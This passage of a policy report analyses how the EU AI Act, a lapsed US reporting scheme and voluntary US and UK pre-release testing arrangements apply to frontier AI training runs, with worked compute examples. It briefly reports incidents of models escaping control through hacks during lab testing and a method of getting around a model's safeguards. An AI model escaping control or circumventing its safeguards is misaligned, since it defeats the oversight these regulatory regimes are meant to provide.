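None of the reported questions is about the size of a training run or a missing notification, but the AI Office would use the same kind of request to obtain a company's compute records.

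### Developments up to December

In September a Commission spokesman said it was high time that providers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control.

Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these were the August requests or later ones. "Investigating" may mean only that the Commission was asking questions, since a request for information comes before any formal proceedings. By early December, the Commission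 did not appear to have announced formal proceedings or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

Lawyers quoted in the press dispute whether the Act covers the hacks, which happened during testing, because the Act excludes research and testing before release. The argument that a developer owes no notice before release rests partly on the same exclusion, so a judgment by the Court of Justice could also affect notification.

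### From a request to a recall

The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, according to WSGR Data Advisor. These are informal, and many questions may not go beyond this stage.

The European Commission's first formal power, under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, is to request the documentation that a provider has to keep, or any further information the Commission needs to assess compliance. "Further information" is broad enough to cover chip logs, forecasts and the minutes of the meeting at which managers approved a longer run. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible for what they write.

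If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under the European Commission's *Article 92*, after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also evaluate a systemic-risk model to investigate the risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure and allows the Commission to ask for the weights, the source code and as much access as the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't see how officials test its model.

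An evaluation would be less useful for checking a compute figure. An official could count the parameters from the weights, which gives P in the 6 · P · D formula. But the weights don't record D, the number of tokens the company trained on, and the regulation mentions the infrastructure that hosts the model, not the cluster that trained it. The official would still have to rely largely on the company's records.

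Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. In serious cases, it can ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider may instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

In an urgent case, the Commission may order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, and may keep a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight, and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers.

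### Wrong answers and "simple" requests

ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the grounds for a fine. A provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and must have done at least one of the following:

- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act
- failed to comply with a request under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information
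- failed to comply with a measure under Article 93
- refused access for an evaluation

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office headed its August letters "Simple request for information", which may affect whether companies had to reply. According to Mondaq, the Act distinguishes two kinds of request about AI systems, the products built on models, when the AI Office supervises them. A company may ignore a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete reply.

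Article 91, which governs requests about models, makes no such distinction. It states that the provider "shall supply the information requested", and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply. A provider that treats a "simple" request as optional is therefore taking a considerable risk. In practice it would probably get a second chance. Euractiv reports that the Commission can send a new request if the first goes unanswered, and that a company risks a fine if it ignores the new one.

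Suppose the AI Office asks the company behind the example run for its cumulative training compute, and the company gives only the pre-training figure, 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, instead of 1.18 × 10^25. That answer would be incomplete, and the company would struggle to show that it had taken care. A company that answered 1.06 × 10^25 and explained that it had left out the attempts generated during reinforcement learning would be much safer, because the AI Office could see what it had done.

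### Fines for failing to notify

The Commission can probably fine a company for failing to notify it of a training run, because Article 52(1) obliges the provider to notify and Article 101(1)(a) covers any infringement of "the relevant provisions". The duty to notify is as clearly worded as the duties in the later articles, so a company would have a weak argument that Article 52 is a classification procedure and that only the later duties are "relevant". A company that had not yet released its model would have a stronger objection, that it was not yet a "provider". The Commission would therefore have an easier first case against a company that was already selling its model.

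The ground for fines over misleading information is tied to requests under Article 91, and a notice is not a response to one. If a notice contained a false figure, the Commission would presumably rely on Article 101(1)(a) instead, arguing that a false notice does not satisfy Article 52.

The AI Office first has to learn that the run took place. Employees can report a breach through its whistleblower tool, and an engineer who has seen the compute logs would be an unusually good source. Businesses that build on a model can also complain to the Office, though few of them would know how much compute was used to train it.

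The Commission has five years to impose a fine. For a continuing breach, the five years start when the breach ends. Suppose Birch missed its deadline of 13 July 2027 and notified on 3 September. If the breach lasted until the notice, the Commission would have until September 2032. Any request for information about the matter restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in the EU courts. If Birch never notified, the period might never begin. A developer near the threshold therefore has good reason to keep its compute records for at least ten years, including any records of why it did not notify.

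The same regulation slightly changes how companies count deadlines. Periods, including those under the Act itself, begin on the working day after the event. A company that learns on a Friday that its run will pass 10^25 FLOP may therefore get the weekend as extra time to notify. But the regulation is mainly about evaluations and fines, so relying on this rule for a notification would be unwise.

### What the Commission owes in return

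Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. This includes intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, expressly including source code (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 78*). The wording covers both notifications and answers to formal requests. Authorities must also have adequate cybersecurity and delete data once they no longer need it (springlex, *Article 78 Confidentiality*).

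During evaluations and proceedings, companies must file documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, which EU law treats as equivalent to a handwritten one. The signature shows who sent a file and whether anyone has altered it since, but it does not hide the contents. The implementing regulation leaves the technical details of transmission to the Commission and does not itself require encryption.

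RGPD's *Article 78 Confidentiality* includes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive. Article 5 mostly protects people who disclose a secret for a good reason, such as journalism or other free expression, revealing wrongdoing in the public interest, informing their representatives as employees, or protecting another interest that the law recognises. It does not give officials general permission to publish secrets.

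Several other groups could still see a company's documents.

| Reader | Route | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National authorities | A request through the AI Office | Only what they strictly need, often rounded |
| Members of the scientific panel | Advice to the AI Office | Each has signed a declaration of confidentiality |
| Independent experts | Evaluation of a model for the Commission | Secrecy duty; checks on their security and ties to providers |
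| Outside advisers to another company | Access to the file in a case against that company | They may not pass documents to their client |
| Regulators outside the EU | Exchange with the Commission or a member state | An arrangement must guarantee adequate confidentiality |
| Members of the public | A request for access to EU documents | Exceptions for commercial interests and investigations |

The fourth row would probably worry a developer most. Suppose the Commission opens a case against Birch, and the case file contains a document in which Alder describes its cluster. Birch itself would see at most a redacted version, but its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts could normally read the whole document, because Birch has a right to defend itself. The Commission can withhold it from them only in exceptional circumstances, when the likely harm to Alder outweighs the document's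 importance for Birch's defence.

These advisers must not be Birch's employees when they get access. An adviser who joins Birch or a competitor during the investigation, or within three years of its end, has to tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents. The regulation does not forbid the move, even though the adviser may still remember technical details from the documents, such as a cluster's design.

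Alder also has to claim confidentiality for its own secrets. The Commission may ask it to mark them, justify each claim and supply a redacted version, and may treat the information as non-confidential if Alder does not. The Commission can disclose even a genuine secret if it finds an "overriding interest" in disclosure. Alder would then have one week to object. If the Commission rejected the objection, it would have to give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing the secret. A company that supplied documents voluntarily is deemed to have agreed to the access rules, which is a reason to be cautious about attaching a full cluster specification to a notice that requires only a figure and a method.

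Article 78 sets no particular security standard, no date for deletion and no penalty for a leak. A company whose training recipe leaked from the AI Office would have to seek damages under general EU law, and would probably struggle to prove how much the secret had been worth. The duty of confidentiality also does not prevent the Commission from using a company's own records as evidence against it.

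### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001 gives anyone who lives in the EU the right to request documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. A journalist could request Alder's notification. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

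Article 78 generally requires company information to be kept confidential, but Regulation 1049/2001 grants access to documents by default and requires a reason for each refusal. Article 78 does not clearly take priority, because it protects information "in accordance with Union or national law", which includes the access regulation. The Court of Justice has allowed the Commission to presume that whole classes of documents are confidential in merger, cartel and state-aid cases. The Commission would probably ask for the same presumption for its AI Act files, but a court would have to decide whether it applies to a notice that is not part of an investigation.

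The timing of a request could matter more than the presumption. As with the Commission's list of models, secrecy is harder to justify after a model is released, when competitors can roughly estimate its compute. The Commission can also disclose part of a document, so it might give the compute total and black out the method. It normally has to consult the company first, and the company can go to the EU's General Court to challenge a decision to disclose.

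## The US reporting scheme of 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, called for far more information about a training run than the EU's notice requires, but its reporting threshold was ten times as high. The scheme lasted less than fifteen months, and the Commerce Department appears to have collected only one round of answers. The department also drafted a rule for regular reporting, which set out dates, deadlines and topics in unusual detail but never took effect.

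### The order and the first survey

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports. Companies that were developing "potential dual-use foundation models", or showed an intent to develop them, had to report on their training, security and safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

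A dual-use foundation model was a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do seriously dangerous things, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or could easily be modified to do so. As in the EU, a model with safeguards could still meet the definition.

The order's compute thresholds applied until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequence data. The threshold for clusters was a capacity of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second.

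The order also required the department to propose rules that would have made American cloud companies report any foreign customer who rented their machines to train a large model with potential for cyberattacks. Each report would have had to include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the run. A company renting out chips knows who is paying for them, even if a foreign developer never reports itself.

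The legal basis for developers' own reports was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Its core power lets the president make companies accept government orders and give them priority. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains that Biden used a milder information-gathering power in Title VII of the Act. It lets the president require reports and inspect records, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence.

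On 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) describes a speech in which Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo explained that companies would have to disclose models trained with a large amount of compute, along with their safety testing.

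Some of the questions can be inferred from SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), a later comment from a software trade association. It mentions questions about benchmark scores, tests for dangerous capabilities, pauses in development and the role of outside evaluators. SIIA wanted room for longer answers, partly because outside evaluators are rarely in a position to decide whether a model is fit for release.

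### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 11 September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, proposed a rule that would have made reporting routine. The text in the Federal Register (2024) has two triggers:

- conducting any AI training run that uses more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with networking above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second

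BIS planned to deal with biological models in a separate survey. It tripled the minimum networking speed in the order's definition of a cluster, which would have excluded some slower clusters. But it also dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre, so several linked sites might have counted as a single cluster.

The duty applied to US citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under US law, and anyone located in the United States. It applied whether or not the developer sold or released the model, so a university or company that trained a model purely for its own research would have had to report it. In the EU, by contrast, a developer can argue that it owes nothing before release.

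| What the company had to send | When |
|---|---|
| Notice of current activities and plans for the next six months | 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October |
| Answers to BIS's questions | Within 30 days of receiving them |
| Corrections to an incomplete notice or answer | Within 14 days of hearing from BIS |
| Answers to requests for clarification | Within 7 days, unless BIS allowed more time |
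| Confirmation that it had nothing to report | On the quarterly date, for seven quarters after a notice |

A company with settled plans would have first reported a training run three to six months before it started. For example, the first notice of a run planned for 1 September would have been due on 15 April. EU law does not guarantee notice that early.

The American schedule was much worse than the EU's at giving early notice of sudden decisions. A company that decided on 16 April to start training in May could have waited until 15 July to report the run, which might have finished by then. In the EU, the company would have had two weeks from the decision to report it.

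The seven confirmations would have been short emails rather than full reports. They would have kept a company in contact with BIS for nearly two years after its last large run or cluster purchase. BIS gave no detailed reason for choosing seven, but the confirmations would have helped it tell a company with nothing to report from one that had forgotten to report.

The first notice only had to identify the activities. The rule did not ask for a compute estimate or a method of calculation at that stage, as the European Commission does. BIS would have got the details through its questions, which had to cover four subjects and could go further:

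1. Current and planned work on training, developing or producing dual-use foundation models, including the physical and digital security of the training process.
2. Who owns and who holds the model weights, and how the company protects them.
3. The results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and dangerous behaviour, and what the company has done to meet its safety objectives.
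4. Other information about safety and reliability, or about activities and risks that raise national security concerns.

The list does not include training data, though BIS could have asked about it under the first subject. The security of the weights is much more prominent in the list than in the EU's notice.

#### What counted as a training run

The rule counted a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations, which avoided a common source of confusion. It defined training as any process by which a model learns from data, including pre-training and fine-tuning. But the trigger applied to a "training run", and the rule did not specify whether the two stages formed one run, so it was unclear whether to add their operations together.

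Suppose a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total passes the trigger, but neither stage does alone. A model that generates synthetic data is not learning from it, so under the rule's wording, a company could reasonably have left out the compute used to generate that data. The EU requires that compute to be counted if the data is private.

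CCIA (2024), a trade association for computer and internet companies, asked BIS to list the activities that fell outside the definition. CCIA and SIIA wanted BIS to adopt the Frontier Model Forum's principles for counting compute. Those principles would have made figures from different companies easier to compare, but they leave several choices open.

### The example run under the American triggers

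The company behind the example run would have had nothing to report. Its total of 1.2 × 10^25 operations is about 12 per cent of the model trigger. For the cluster trigger, at the H100's peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, a company would have needed:

10^20 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 101,000 chips

The example run used 8,000, about 8 per cent of that. Utilisation makes no difference here, because the rule used the theoretical maximum speed.

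The two triggers were fairly consistent with each other. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of 101,000 H100s would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, while a cluster of 8,000 would take about a year. The cluster trigger therefore covered organisations that could carry out a reportable run in about a month, whether or not they planned one.

However, the rule did not specify a number format. At the H100's 8-bit peak speed, about 51,000 chips would have been enough to require a report. The owner of 60,000 chips could not have told from the rule whether it had to report them.

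BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies, and possibly none at first. It noted that all, or virtually all, of the models then in use had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 passed that threshold in 2025.

### Why the reports went to BIS

Shortly after the order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The order told NIST to write guidance on red-team testing, and companies were to report the results of tests that followed that guidance. But neither NIST nor the institute had the power to demand those results.

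The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already had the power to require information from companies. The Defense Production Act gives this power to the president, who had delegated it to the Commerce Department in an earlier order, and the department had passed it on to BIS. The bureau was using it to survey industries that supply the armed forces, so it had procedures and confidentiality rules in place.

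This legal basis also shaped the reasons BIS gave for the rule. BIS argued that makers of military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software would increasingly depend on these models, so the government needed to know how many American companies could build them and whether the models were reliable and secure. It said the government also needed to prepare defence suppliers for enemies who might use such models to develop weapons. The scheme included safety tests largely as evidence about the defence industry's supplies and the threats it faced.

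A practical weakness of the arrangement was that the officials who tested models would not automatically have seen the reports. The *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* from IAPS, an AI policy research institute, recommended clear criteria for passing safety information to other bodies. It also suggested that BIS could become a clearing house, sorting reports before sharing them.

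#### Confidentiality on paper and by email

Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act forbids the government to disclose the information it collects, unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. BIS promised to treat everything companies submitted under the rule as confidential. This approach is simpler than the EU procedure, in which a company may have to mark and justify each secret.

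Trade groups also wanted the rule to expressly exempt the reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government documents. The reports were probably exempt already, because the Act exempts information that another statute forbids an agency to disclose. Express wording would still have avoided disputes about whether that exemption applied.

The technical protection was much weaker, because the rule had companies send their notices to an ordinary government email address. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and emailing the password separately does little good if an intruder can read the inbox. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) supported the rule but also asked for an encrypted file-sharing platform. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Representative Nancy Mace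 had raised the same concern at a hearing in March, citing a hack of Commerce Department emails the year before. This was the easiest part of the proposal to fix, because critics and supporters agreed about it.

### The dispute over burden and timing

BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. Spread over 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. CCIA and SIIA thought the estimate was too low, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The Chamber said a report would need input from lawyers and from the people who run the clusters, build and test the models, and forecast customers' demand for compute.

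None of the three offered its own figure. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, each company would have spent about 3,300 hours, less than two years of one person's work. A run of 10^26 operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, so the Center for AI Policy reasonably called the expense minimal by comparison. The seven-day deadline for clarifications deserves more criticism, because the few engineers who could answer might be busy with the run.

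CCIA and SIIA proposed reports once or twice a year, and the Chamber wanted them annually. CCIA also asked for 60 days to answer questions. Annual notices would have made the scheme much less useful as an early warning, because each notice covered only six months of plans. A run that started in the other half of the year could have finished before BIS learned of it.

The trade groups had a stronger case on repeated reporting. CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company would have to describe the same cluster every quarter. In its introduction to the rule, BIS promised a simple notification for companies with no changes to report, but the draft regulation itself did not clearly provide for one.

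Supporters of reporting worried that even quarterly notices would be too slow. IAPS wanted BIS to be able to request extra reports after a sudden advance. In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry (2024) asked for notice within one week when a model showed an unexpected dangerous capability. Chaudhry also wanted the raw data from red-team tests, because averages can hide a rare but dangerous result.

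BIS would have depended on companies to come forward, a more basic problem that Chaudhry's proposed chip registry addressed. Chip-makers would have reported large sales and data centres would have reported their chips, so that BIS could look for big clusters whose owners had sent no notice. But the registry would have imposed duties on many more companies than the rule itself.

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) raised the common objection that compute thresholds can miss strong models, and added that they could burden open-source projects. That burden was unlikely in 2024 because hardly any open-source project could have afforded a run of 10^26 operations.

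### Whether the Defense Production Act allowed it

Republicans attacked the legal basis before the survey went out. Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024) quotes Senator Mike Rounds denying that AI was a national emergency. At the March hearing, Mace called the use of the Act "executive overreach and quite frankly illegal". Representative Gerry Connolly, a Democrat, replied that Biden had to act because Congress was unlikely to pass any law on AI.

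Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, sets out the case against in more detail. The Act is about national defence, and it lets the president gather information only for its own "enforcement or administration". Presidents had mostly used it to secure physical goods such as minerals, vaccines and military equipment, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra also thought courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

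Part of this argument does not apply to section 4.2, which concerns reliable AI for national defence and critical infrastructure. Mehra objects to aims such as labelling AI content and preventing bias, which come from other parts of the order. The Act also expressly allows studies of industrial capability, with no requirement that goods be scarce. A paperwork duty for at most 15 companies does not look like a decision of vast economic importance, although Mehra expected compliance costs to be significant.

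The survey of January 2024 was therefore probably lawful. The legality of the quarterly rule was more doubtful, because an open-ended duty to hand over safety-test results is harder to describe as an industry study. No court appears to have ruled on either. The Center for AI Policy urged Congress to authorise the reports explicitly, which would have settled the question.

### The end of the scheme

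President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Three days later he signed another order telling agencies to review their actions under the old one and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

BIS had not finalised its rule by then. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the rule's entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still lists it as a proposal. BIS appears to have published neither a final rule nor a formal withdrawal. A proposed rule has no legal force, so no company ever owed a quarterly report under it.

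The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act. BIS held its survey power under an older order, so a later administration could probably survey AI companies again without new legislation. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Trump invoked one of them for oil production on 22 October (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*), so Congress has presumably extended the powers.

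In February 2026, Trump's Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain the company's models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth would probably have relied on the Act's power to compel production, which is far more coercive than the reporting duty Republicans had called overreach. In a June 2026 executive order, the administration chose a voluntary scheme, rather than the Act, for getting early access to new models.

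The companies' answers to the 2024 survey should still be confidential, because section 705(d) protects them whether or not the order survives.

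## Early access for US agencies and the UK AI Security Institute

Neither the US federal government nor the UK government now requires companies to report their training runs, but companies voluntarily give officials in both countries access to many leading models before public release. Officials usually get this access once there is a model to test, often months after a company would have had to notify the European Commission.

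### Testing agreements with CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service, these gave the government access to each company's "major new models" before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a press release of 5 May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI has also renegotiated the first two agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

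The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research. Developers often supply a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what it could do for someone who got around them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified environments. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

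NIST's announcement doesn't mention training runs. The agreements do not appear to be public, so they may contain more than the announcement does. A company that wants a test before release has to tell CAISI roughly when the model will be ready, but there is no sign that it has to give the size of the training run or any details of the data. Other large developers, such as Meta and Amazon, were not among the five companies with announced agreements.

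### What Executive Order 14409 asks for

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to create a test and a framework.

The test is a classified benchmark that measures a model's skill at advanced cyber tasks. A model that scores above a threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also works on cybersecurity, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. CAISI has no formal role in that decision.

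The framework is a voluntary arrangement that lets developers do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can, for example, strengthen the security of critical infrastructure

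This part of the order doesn't mention compute. The example run, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, could produce a covered model if the model turned out to be good at hacking, while one trained with ten times as much compute could fall outside the order if it wasn't. Nobody can run the benchmark before the model exists, and developers can't easily predict the result because the test is classified.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, not from the public launch. Suppose Alder, the imagined company that must notify the European Commission by 25 January 2027, releases its model to trusted partners on 17 June and to the public on 1 July. The American review would start no earlier than 18 May, almost four months after the EU deadline. Alder could contact the government sooner, since the order allows questions about models under development, but it would not have to.

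Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### Two models withdrawn and one held back

Ten days later, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which had drafted the abandoned reporting rule, used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including the company's foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. Florence, El-Mallawany and colleagues (2026) write that it had ninety minutes to do so in *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion*, a court filing for the campaign group Protect Democracy.

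Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find. The government did not include its evidence in its letter, so outsiders can't tell whose assessment was better.

Anthropic worked with the US government and the UK AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but this early access did not prevent the dispute.

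Mythos 5 came back first, for a group of unnamed trusted partners. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported on 1 July that Fable 5 was available worldwide again. Cyber Security News (2026) reported the terms in the department's letter. Anthropic had agreed to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the two models, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

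This promise about future models comes closer than any other known American arrangement to a duty to give advance notice. But it concerns the models' release, so Anthropic could apparently keep it without reporting the start of a training run.

While the controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, as Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The next day OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the company had been previewing it with the government for a month, so the contact began around the time Trump signed the order, or slightly before.

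Axios reported that the government had approved the 20 companies, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026). By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through it with selected companies the next day but did not publish it. Most of what is known comes from people briefed on those meetings, whom Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites.

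By their account, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It leaves out open models, although Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering adding them. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the 30-day review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

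Officials also encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible. Testing a late version makes the tests more relevant, because further training can change a model's abilities. But it leaves less time to fix anything the testers find, and makes the framework even less useful as a warning that a large run is under way.

People in the industry told Semafor that companies outside the meetings might not volunteer for a review they knew little about. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners.

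Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and later sued. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of those records. According to that summary, the framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, and another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before release. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so the government was clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework.

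The government relied partly on an exemption for classified information. This is surprising because the order classifies only the benchmark, and in August an official defended the secrecy by saying unclassified material need not be "broadcast" to everyone. The seven pages may include details of the benchmark, or the government may have classified the document later.

### Whether this is licensing

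Critics with very different politics call the result a licensing system. In June the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that events had confirmed its author's early warning about the order. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the scheme was more arbitrary than Biden's. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the argument most fully. Its author, Adam Conner, accepts that no single step creates a licence. But the government now sets the standard, influences who gets a model first and, in OpenAI's case, cleared the public launch. After the action against Anthropic, other companies have good reason to agree to requests that are nominally voluntary.

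Conner also worries about favouritism, since a president could secretly delay one company's model while clearing a competitor's. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly objects that the government can suspend a company's main product under criteria the public has never seen.

The administration's main answer is the text of the order, which calls the framework voluntary and disclaims licensing. Just Security adds that the order could not have created a licence anyway, because it invokes no law that would allow one. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* agrees that section 3(c) rules out mandatory approval, but points out that the benchmark would be a good foundation for a later government that wanted to require it.

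The disclaimer limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The export controls were therefore consistent with the order's wording, whether or not export law allowed them.

"Licensing" is legally inaccurate, because no published rule forbids a company to release a model without asking the government. The word is a fair description of the choice facing OpenAI or Anthropic, since either company would take a serious commercial risk by ignoring the government. It fits developers of open models much less well, because the framework reportedly excludes those models. Whatever control the government has over releases, it still has no regular source of information about training.

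### The White House Accord

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarises a later promise that does cover training, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several large technology companies signed on 29 September. They agreed to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers during training and deployment. An internal team and outside auditors check the controls, and a board committee reviews the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding".

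On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and aim for its board committee to meet by 31 January 2027. As reported, the audits go to the board, and the companies don't have to tell the government that a run has begun. They will still need records of what happened during training, because an auditor can hardly check the monitoring without them.

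### Britain's agreements and the American block

The UK AI Security Institute has access to models through voluntary agreements. The British government has published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these describe cooperation in general terms and do not legally bind the companies. The detailed terms for the institute's testing do not appear to be public.

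In 2026 the institute's access also depended on the US government. The Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the newest American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing had resumed, including on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to the announcement, carried in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), this followed work with developers and the US government. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* confirmed that the institute again had access to major US models before release.

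The legal basis for the block is unclear, and so is whether the block could return. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, a company could be willing to help the British institute and still have to refuse.

#### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies also made a broader set of promises, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, at the AI summit that Britain and South Korea hosted in Seoul in May 2024. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

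The signatories agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. Each company would set the level at which risks became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies would publish how they did this and, as appropriate, share more detailed information with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

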